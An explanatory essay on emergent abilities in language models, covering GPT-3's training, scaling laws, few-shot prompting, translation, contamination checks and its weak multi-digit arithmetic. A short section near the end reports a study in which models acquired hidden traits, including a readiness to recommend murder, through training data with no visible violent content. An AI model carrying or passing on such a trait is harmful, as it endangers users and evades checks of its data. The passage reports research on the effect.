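# Emergent abilities in large language models: what GPT-3 learned without being trained for it, and why its arithmetic was weak

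## How GPT-3 was trained, and two meanings of "emergent"

GPT-3 is a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020. A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. GPT-3 was trained only to predict how documents continue, most of them web pages. The finished model could also translate, answer quiz questions and unscramble words, but it failed at sums that a schoolchild can do. Researchers came to call such unplanned abilities "emergent". The word has two meanings, one about what the model was trained to do and one about how an ability depends on the model's size, and an ability can be emergent in either sense without the other.

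### Predicting the next token

Given the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on to make some", a language model outputs a probability for every possible continuation, perhaps 0.6 for "tea", 0.2 for "coffee" and almost 0 for "gravel". During training, the software compares these probabilities with the word that came next in the document. If the word was "tea", it adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "tea" would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this at billions of positions in the text. This main phase of training is called pretraining. To write text, the trained model picks a likely continuation, adds it to the end and runs again.

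The model's internal numbers are called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The pieces of text are called tokens. A common word is often one token, and a rare word is often several. A number may be one token or may be split into runs of a few digits. GPT-3 uses the same method of splitting text as its predecessor, GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this method to split a collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

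Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token was "tea" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is 0.51. If the model gave it a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An average loss of 2 over a large body of text means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

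Training optimizes only this average. A token in a French sentence counts as much as one in a recipe, and the last digit of a sum on a homework page is one token among hundreds of billions.

### How loss falls with size

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their study a few months before GPT-3. They trained many models of the Transformer type, the neural-network design that GPT-3 also uses, with sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. (They left out the parameters that merely encode tokens and their positions, because the trend came out cleaner that way.) For models with ample data, trained until they stopped improving, the loss L followed a simple function of the parameter count N:

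$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.076, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

The constant N_c depends on the vocabulary and has no fundamental meaning. The exponent does the work. Make a model ten times larger and N_c cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{L(10N)}{L(N)} = 10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$$

So increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, and doubling it cuts the loss by about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for 1.5 billion parameters, the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and 1.6 when extended to 175 billion.

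Those returns are small but regular, so a company about to spend a great deal of money on one large model can fit the curve on cheap models first and estimate what the expensive one will achieve. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget of computation between model size and data, and their fit put most of it into size. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and trained on a little under twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the building of models as large as GPT-3 to that conclusion.

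The formula is a fit to data, not a law of nature. Taken literally, it implies that an infinitely large model would have zero loss, which cannot be right because no reader can always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must eventually flatten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a minimum loss to the equation and treats any such curve as a local empirical model. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the coefficients can also change with the architecture and the range of model sizes.

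A bigger limitation for studying abilities is that L is an average. A 16% drop might come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from much better guesses on a few kinds of token. The formula is the same in both cases, and it has no term for individual abilities such as translation or addition.

### Eight models from one recipe

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3, used alone, means the largest. The researchers built the series partly to test whether the smooth trend in loss would continue, and whether scores on language tasks would follow it. The trend in loss continued over a further hundredfold increase in computation, with only small deviations from the predicted curve.

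All eight models share a basic design and a training mixture. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Two collections of books supplied 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from this mixture. The larger models processed more text per update (3.2 million tokens for the largest, half a million for the smallest) and adjusted their weights in smaller steps, because large models train better that way.

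The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same data, so differences in their scores mostly reflect differences in size. Rogers and Luccioni, in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), show that comparison is harder when data and size both change. Between Google's BERT of 2018 and its PaLM of 2022, parameters grew about 1,500-fold and training data about 260-fold, so nobody can tell which increase caused the improvement.

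The larger GPT-3 models also took more computation to train. Each training token requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, so the largest model used about 1,400 times the computation of the smallest. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is two or three times larger than the one before, but the next model, at 175 billion, is more than thirteen times larger. If an ability is missing at 13 billion and present at 175 billion, we cannot tell from these models whether it arrived gradually or all at once.

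### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompting

Users give a task to a model that only continues text by writing the task into its input, called the prompt. The prompt might say "Translate English to French" and then give the word "cheese". Ideally, the most likely continuation is then "fromage". This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples. One-shot prompting adds one solved example, such as "bread" with its translation, "pain". Few-shot prompting adds several. The GPT-3 tests typically used between 10 and 100, which is as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model can take in at once.

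None of this changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes them by continuing the training on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues chose not to fine-tune GPT-3. They called what happens inside a prompt "in-context learning", and left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

The setting affects accuracy a good deal. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the few-shot format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points over zero-shot but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Whether a model can do a task therefore depends on how it is prompted as well as on the model itself.

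### Untargeted abilities

In the first meaning of "emergent", an ability is emergent if no part of the training aimed at it. A plainer word for this is "untargeted". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their main example is GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a prompt, which they say was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

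Rogers and Luccioni fairly object that an ability the developers did not target may still have come from the training text. A model that produces plausible chess moves, for example, has presumably seen many published chess games. They count at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models, including one that just means "learned from the pretraining data", the reverse of a property the model was never trained for. If an emergent ability is one that could not have come from anything in the training text, they know of no evidence that any exists, since nobody had a method for tracing an output back through so much text. If the word means only that the developers did not know the relevant text was there, then training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. It is still true that OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-3 to translate, however much French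 its training text contained.

### Abilities absent in small models

The second meaning, now the standard one, concerns size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of performance against scale, they expect scores to stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the line from the smaller models. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, reports that the paper was cited more than 5,500 times within four years.

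Wei and colleagues took their general notion of emergence, that "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who got it from *More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws of physics, but he disputed the idea that someone who knows those laws can, in principle, work out everything else. He argued that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that these need research of their own.

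One of Anderson's examples is a series of increasingly heavy molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second as the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips a tenth as often. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule made by a living thing has about 40 atoms and keeps its handedness permanently. The same quantum mechanics governs all of these molecules, but it no longer makes sense to expect the sugar to flip.

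The change in this series is gradual. Anderson also discusses sharp transitions, such as the sudden appearance of order in a crystal, but an increase in quantity can change how something behaves without a sudden jump. Steinhardt also used "emergence" for both gradual and abrupt changes, and reserved "phase transition" for abrupt ones. Wei and colleagues, however, included a threshold in their description of what an emergent ability looks like.

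The new properties Anderson described in physics require new concepts, and often a new science, whereas a sudden rise in a test score requires neither. For this reason, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to equating emergence with sudden improvement. They want evidence that the model has organised itself internally so that a simpler description, one that ignores the individual parameters, is enough to predict its behaviour. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, largely agree, and add that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have never been tested in this way. This seems the right standard for using the word in Anderson's sense. The definition by size is the useful one for the narrower question of whether what large models will do can be predicted from small ones, and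 "emergent ability" is best kept for that definition.

### Untargeted but smooth, targeted but sudden

TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, shows an untargeted ability that grows steadily. Brown and colleagues did not train any of their models to answer quiz questions. These are the few-shot scores of all eight:

| Parameters | Times larger than the previous model | TriviaQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
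| 125 million | – | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 2.1 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 1.9 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 13.5 | 71.2 |

Each model scores higher than the next smaller one. The final gain of 13.7 points is the largest in the table, but it spans nearly four doublings of size and is the smallest per doubling. A good score in the eighth row was predictable from the first seven. Two-digit addition, which training also didn't target, improved more abruptly. Scores stayed below 12% up to 6.7 billion parameters, then reached 55.5% at 13 billion. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the scoring method.

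Wei and colleagues' own list includes the opposite case, abilities that developers trained for but that appeared only in models past a certain size. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, to add eight-digit numbers while writing out the intermediate steps. Although the training targeted this specific task, writing out the steps helped only in models of 40 million parameters or more. In another, Google researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, so that they would follow instructions for new tasks. This made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and it first improved performance at 68 billion.

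In these two cases, the benefit of a training method appears suddenly. This is slightly different from an ability appearing suddenly, though Wei and colleagues count both as emergent. The size thresholds also depend on more than the task. Another group soon got much smaller models with a different architecture to follow instructions, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower the size at which an ability first appears.

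## What GPT-3 could do without being trained for it

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing sets of language tasks and on several they invented. Most of the abilities they found were emergent only in the sense that training did not target them. Scores rose fairly smoothly from the smallest model to the largest.

### Learning a task from examples

GPT-2 already had a weak form of in-context learning, the broadest of these abilities. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, and answered 4% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA, within 3 points of human performance, and answered 29.9% of Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues had seen GPT-2's results and thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with size. OpenAI therefore anticipated this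 ability rather more than Bommasani and colleagues suggest.

On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in its prompt. That was above the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model that researchers had fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, but well below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system.

Brown and colleagues point out that a single stretch of training text sometimes contains the same small task several times, as in a glossary or a list of misspelled words with their corrections. A model that works out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the later ones better, so ordinary pretraining encourages learning from examples.

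Larger models also benefited more from the examples. Across 42 tests, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. But examples made little difference on the Winograd schemas, where the model must work out which noun a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on them with no examples and 88.6% with several.

### Translation

In a piece from the venture-capital firm a16z, a developer recalls giving a language model five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth in English. The model translated the sixth into French, but the result was about as bad as replacing each word using a dictionary. The developers were amazed, but others saw a bot that translated badly.

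GPT-3 translated well enough to be compared with specialised systems. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. The last column gives the best earlier results Brown and colleagues found for systems trained on translated sentence pairs.

| Direction | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Trained on sentence pairs |
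|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

Given 64 examples, GPT-3 scored about 12 points higher when translating into English than out of it, as expected for a model trained on 93% English text. It beat specialised systems at translating French and German into English, though the researchers suspected that stronger systems existed.

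A single example nearly doubled GPT-3's BLEU score for translating Romanian into English, from 19.9 to 38.6. One example is too little to teach a language, so the model must have learned the Romanian it knew during pretraining, and the example showed it what task to perform.

### Analogies, scrambled words and invented words

Until 2005 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, included analogy questions, which gave a pair of words such as "audacious" and "boldness" and asked which of five other pairs had the same relationship. On 374 of these questions, GPT-3 scored 65.2% with several examples in the prompt, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none. The average college applicant scored 57%, and guessing would give 20%. GPT-3 therefore beat the average applicant only when its prompt included examples. The 13-billion-parameter model scored more than 10 points lower than GPT-3, and smaller models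 gained little from the examples.

For the unscrambling tasks, Brown and colleagues took 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted them in five ways and asked for the originals. These are the percentages of words that GPT-3 recovered:

| Distortion | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or spaces inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n (succession) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
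| All but the first two and last two letters shuffled | opoepnnt (opponent) | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab (inevitably) | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| All but the first and last letter shuffled | criroptuon (corruption) | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Letters reversed | stcejbo (objects) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different few-shot figures, including 66.9% for the first task.)

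A person would find reversing a word the easiest of the last four tasks, because it doesn't require searching for a word that fits. GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than letters, so all five tasks are harder for it than they look.

The researchers thought it unlikely that such puzzles appear in the training text. Since GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples, they concluded that it learns to do them from the prompt. I am a little less certain, because some of the improvement may come from recognising what is wanted, as it may have with Romanian. But the score on the first task kept rising, from 45% with one example to 67% with a hundred, and I doubt a model would need a hundred examples just to recognise the task.

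Another test used invented words. Given a definition of "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then had ice cream. It also used four other invented words sensibly. These examples demonstrate the ability but don't measure it, although the researchers published every attempt. They did the same for grammar correction, where GPT-3 fixed most of the sentences but left out of one that a house was rented cheaply.

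### News articles

Brown and colleagues gave models of different sizes the headlines and subheadings of 25 articles from a news website and had them write matching articles of about 200 words. For each model, around 80 people in the United States judged whether articles were written by a person or a machine. Guessing would be right half the time. Readers were right 86% of the time for articles by a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model and 52% for the largest. When the largest model wrote articles of about 500 words, readers were also right 52% of the time.

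In-context learning let GPT-3 do tasks it had not been trained for. Given only the first sentence of a proposed news story, GPT-3 often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. It wrote news reliably only after the researchers put three real news articles in the prompt.

The test measures how convincing an article sounds, so an article can do well despite factual errors. The most convincing article, which only 12% of readers identified correctly, was about a split in the United Methodist Church. In it, the Evangelical United Brethren break away from the church in 1968, but they actually merged with the Methodists that year.

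### Italian, Python and JavaScript

Programming is the best-known ability that people say OpenAI discovered by accident. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, an online note by Matuschak last updated in July 2023, quotes a news report of a conference talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research and an author of the GPT-3 paper. According to the report, OpenAI unexpectedly found during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript.

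The evidence for this popular story is thin. The talk came more than two years after GPT-3's release, and the reporter paraphrased the details about Italian, Python and JavaScript. The reporter quotes Amodei directly only on a more general point, that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

The documents from 2020 make the story believable but less dramatic. GPT-3's Italian should not have astonished anyone, because OpenAI deliberately let in more text in languages other than English, which it had filtered out for GPT-2. Brown and colleagues even tested translation from three of those languages. Their paper also names code completion as a useful application of language models in general, but none of their tests required GPT-3 to write a program. OpenAI seems to have known that such models might help programmers without checking how well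 GPT-3 could program.

By October 2020, code generation was a known ability of GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop on the model that researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere held that month. One participant spoke of the model's large "capability surface". Because GPT-3 accepts any text as input, nobody can list in advance everything it might do. I think this part of the JavaScript story is sound. Developers find an ability only when somebody thinks to ask for it, and a million users think of more things to ask than a research team does.

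### Where GPT-3 did no better than guessing

Besides arithmetic, GPT-3 also did poorly on the Words in Context test, in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It got 49.4% right, and random guessing would get 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but none worked well.

It also struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ANLI, a set of such questions that its makers chose to be difficult for language models, every smaller model scored at chance, about 33%, even with examples. On the hardest of its three rounds GPT-3 covered almost half the distance from chance to the best fine-tuned system. (That one does look emergent in the second sense.)

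GPT-3 also did poorly on some reading tests. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English exams, it scored 46.8%, while the best system scored 90.0%.

Brown and colleagues suspected that these failures had a common cause. GPT-3 processes text strictly from left to right, so it cannot use the second sentence when processing the first. This would hurt performance most on tasks that require looking back and comparing two passages. They did not test this explanation against a model that processes text in both directions, so it remains a conjecture, although it fits the pattern of failures.

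The evidence on GPT-3's grasp of everyday physics is mixed. The researchers noticed informally that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Yet it scored 82.8% on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of practical physical knowledge, more than any earlier system but still over 10 points below people. The score is less impressive because PIQA supplies the possible answers, so the model only has to assign the right one a higher probability. Also, 29% of the questions overlapped with GPT-3's training text, so the researchers marked the result with an asterisk. But a model 25 times smaller also did better on the overlapping questions, by about the same margin, which suggests that those questions are simply easier.

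### Untargeted but not unexposed

Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to translate, code or do arithmetic. But Rogers and Luccioni object that an ability nobody targeted may still come from the training text, and their objection holds for all three.

About 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text, or billions of words, were in languages other than English. GPT-2 had learned some French from only 10 megabytes of it that its filtering had missed. Participants in a workshop summarised by Tamkin and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3's training text also contained computer code and tables of data. It contained sums too, including a few that also appeared in OpenAI's arithmetic test.

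GPT-3 may have seen the test questions themselves during training. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove them from the training text, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. So they flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. This flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed. In three reading tests, the flagged passages were in the training text but the questions and answers were not. By contrast, 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas were in the training text, and GPT-3's score was 2.6% lower on the clean ones.

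Copied answers therefore explain little of GPT-3's performance. But this check detects only test items that were also in the training data, so it would miss practice on similar items. For example, it would find nothing if a model had read a million translated sentences, none of which were in the test.

Brown and colleagues themselves describe a range. At one end, the training text contains examples just like the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of question. At the far end it learns a skill from nothing but the prompt. They put translation firmly among the things learned in pretraining, and the scrambled and invented words near the far end. That ordering seems right to me, and it has an awkward consequence for anyone impressed by untargeted abilities. GPT-3 was worst, by and large, at the tasks it was least likely to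 have met before. (The comparison is rough, since unscrambling also suffers from the way the model reads letters.)

### Why predicting text might require other skills

Exposure to French web pages doesn't explain why a model that only guesses words would learn to translate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave an argument for why it would in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast.

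Text on the internet records people summarising, conversing, solving problems and doing many other activities. To predict it well, a model must predict how each activity continues. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the simplest case, a maths problem. The answer is the most likely text to come next, so a model that can find it will predict better than one that can't. Training rewards better prediction, so it indirectly rewards the skill.

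Sutskever's example is the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is a name. A system that can narrow it down to two or three suspects must have picked up something important about the plot. Sutskever granted that "understanding" is hard to define, and thought prediction had the advantage that anyone can measure it.

I find this convincing as an account of what a perfect predictor would need, but much less informative about GPT-3. GPT-3 had a limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 English words, so it could have used only the last few pages of the novel. A model can also get part of the reward with a simpler method, such as guessing whichever name has come up most in those pages, and training will favour that method for as long as it is easier to find.

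Training also gives little reward for predicting the culprit's name, which is one word in a whole book and gets no extra weight. A participant in the workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarise made a similar complaint that people care far more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition, while some language models treat the two alike. So Sutskever's argument gives a reason to expect useful skills from prediction, but it can't be used to work out which ones a given model will have, or how good they will be.

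### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that researchers have been crediting models with abilities that depend on examples in the prompt. If a prompt contains solved examples, they say, success shows that the model can learn from them, much as a fine-tuned model learns from its training set, but not that it already had the ability. Testing what a model can do by itself requires a prompt without examples.

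They also wanted to exclude instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, so they compared davinci, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with three smaller models that had not been instruction-tuned either. Earlier work had called 14 of their 22 tasks emergent in GPT-3. They picked seven more at random from the same collection, and the last was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They used Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability.

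With no examples in the prompt, davinci did no better than chance on nine of the tasks. On another nine it beat chance, but its scores were predictable from those of smaller models. On two of the remaining four, it beat chance by less than 5%. The other two tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires a feel for language, and knowledge of Hindu mythology, which requires memory. Lu and colleagues conclude that no emergent ability to reason remains without examples in the prompt.

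That leaves instruction-tuned models, which solve many tasks without any examples. To explain this, they propose "implicit" in-context learning, in which instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something that works like a set of examples. As evidence, they compared GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters. GPT-J got five examples and Flan-T5-large got none. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did clearly better than chance or neither did. The researchers argue that the two models should have succeeded on different tasks if instruction tuning produced a quite different kind of ability.

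The first experiment is the stronger of the two. The researchers rewrote the prompts to suit models without instruction tuning, read 50 outputs per task to check that the scoring had not missed correct answers, and confirmed that the earlier results returned when they restored the examples. Its choice of smaller models is a weakness, however. GPT-J comes from a different organisation and was trained on different text, so the models differ in more than size, and the experiment tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

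I find the overlap less persuasive, because two models can pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones while using different methods. Lu and colleagues leave the mechanism of implicit in-context learning to future work, so for now it is a hypothesis that fits the scores.

OpenAI's own results also contain a counterexample. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 did sums better without examples than any of the smaller models did with them. This ability depends strongly on size but doesn't require in-context learning. The 22 tasks don't test it, because their arithmetic consists of word problems and a trick version that makes no sense without examples.

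Even if the whole argument is right, it concerns the second meaning of "emergent" and leaves the first almost unaffected. Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and feelings, and a test of understanding short stories about odd behaviour are among the nine tasks where davinci's success was predictable. The researchers looked at 50 questions from each and judged that none could be answered from memory alone. GPT-3 did better than chance on both, with no examples and no training aimed at either. These abilities are therefore untargeted, though perhaps weak, and they grew predictably. In-context learning is also untargeted, so using it to explain the other abilities still leaves one surprising ability to explain.

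Lu and colleagues make their broadest claim when they extend their findings to any model, whatever its size, that invents facts or needs careful prompting. They name GPT-4, which they did not test. They included GSM8K because even the latest models of the time struggled with it, but current models solve nearly all of it. That doesn't refute the paper, because developers now train models specifically for mathematical reasoning. Developers now train for so many of the abilities GPT-3 had without such training that testing the models of 2026 can no longer settle the question about GPT-3.

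### Traits from unrelated text

A person reading the training text can't always recognise where an ability came from, although I have assumed so far that they could. Hughes (2026), in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, reports on a study in which models picked up traits from one another through their training data. The traits included a liking for owls and a readiness to recommend murder. The models picked up the violent trait even though the data contained no reference to violence, and the researchers could not explain why.

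A preference for owls is a trait rather than an ability, so this result is only loosely related to GPT-3's ability in French. But it makes the idea of exposure harder to use, because a search for overlapping passages, like the one OpenAI ran on its test questions, would have found nothing about murder in that data.

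## GPT-3's arithmetic results

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a language model has learned a skill or only memorized examples, because a short program can generate thousands of new problems and check every answer. Brown and colleagues wrote ten small arithmetic tests for GPT-3, and its scores ranged from perfect to almost zero.

### Ten tests of 2,000 problems

Eight of the tests cover addition and subtraction of numbers with two to five digits. The ninth covers multiplication of two-digit numbers, and the tenth combines three single digits, as in 6+(4×8). For each test the researchers generated 2,000 random problems and gave the same problems to all eight models.

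"Two-digit" here means any whole number from 0 to 99, and "five-digit" means any from 0 to 99,999. About a fifth of the problems in each addition or subtraction test therefore contain at least one shorter number. For example, one of the four-digit problems is 9923 plus 617. In subtraction, either number may be larger, so about half of the answers are negative.

The problems were questions in English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and the model had to give the answer directly, without any working. In the few-shot setting, 50 solved problems of the same kind came first. The scoring rule was exact match, so an answer of 123 instead of 124 earned no more than an answer of 7. These are the percentages that the 175-billion-parameter model got right:

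| Test | Example | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 48 plus 76 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 34 minus 53 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 556 plus 497 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 509 minus 488 | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 9923 plus 617 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 6209 minus 3365 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
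| Five-digit addition | 65360 plus 16204 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 40649 minus 78746 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 24 times 42 | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three single digits | 6+(4×8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

(The running text of the paper gives 80.2% for three-digit addition, a difference of four problems.)

Guessing would score close to zero on most of these tests. Even the most common answer in two-digit addition, 99, is right only 1% of the time. The last test is an exception. Multiplying by zero and subtracting equal numbers often give 0, so a program that always printed 0 would score about 9%. GPT-3's 9.8% with no examples is barely better than that, and its 21.3% with fifty examples is only about 12 points better.

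A single example raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, presumably by showing the model what was wanted, as with Romanian. Accuracy on the harder tests kept improving with more examples, up to 50, and it is less clear how the other 49 helped.

### Scores by model size

With 50 examples in the prompt, the eight models got these percentages right:

| Parameters | Two-digit + | Two-digit − | Three-digit + | Three-digit − | Four-digit + | Two-digit × | Three single digits |
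|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 52.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
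| 175 billion | 100.0 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 94.2 | 25.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

On the five-digit tests, none of the seven smaller models got more than one problem in 2,000 right, however many examples it had.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, use three-digit addition as an example of an ability that appears abruptly. Accuracy is under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They compare the graph to a hockey stick, with the ability coming after "several orders of magnitude of nothing". That description is a little too strong, because the six smallest models span less than two orders of magnitude and their scores, though very low, do grow, with 3, 9, 6, 11, 15 and 18 sums right out of 2,000.

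Most of the rise in three-digit addition accuracy falls in the wide gap between the two largest models, so the results don't show whether it was gradual or sudden. Two-digit addition is better evidence of a sudden change, because its accuracy jumped when the model's size only doubled.

The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did better at addition with one example in the prompt than with fifty. With one, it scored 73.0% on two-digit addition and 15.4% on three-digit addition. The 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion models also added two-digit numbers better with one example. Brown and colleagues' summary that the second-largest model could do two-digit sums only half the time is therefore true only in the few-shot setting.

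GPT-3 without examples scored higher than the smaller models with examples on nine of the ten tests. On the tenth, which uses three single-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 9.95% and GPT-3 scored 9.75%, but both scores are close to what a program that always prints 0 would get.

### What an extra digit costs

The school method for addition repeats one step. Add the digits in a column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the 1 if there is one, and move left. Someone who gets each column right 93% of the time will get about 80% of three-digit sums right, as GPT-3 did. The same person should do only slightly worse on longer numbers:

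$$0.93^3 \approx 0.80, \qquad 0.93^4 \approx 0.75, \qquad 0.93^5 \approx 0.70$$

GPT-3 scored 25.5% on four digits and 9.3% on five. Whatever it was doing with three-digit sums, it could not reliably repeat it for one more column. (The way GPT-3 splits long numbers into tokens probably has something to do with this.)

Brown and colleagues read the four- and five-digit scores as "at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers of digits". *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) concludes from GPT-3's poor scores on longer numbers that it "did not effectively learn to perform arithmetic operations". Both descriptions fit the scores, but the second is more accurate if learning arithmetic means learning the general method. In the same study, GPT-2, a much smaller model, did well at four and five digits after it was fine-tuned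 on sums with the numbers broken into their parts. So the task doesn't need a model of GPT-3's size.

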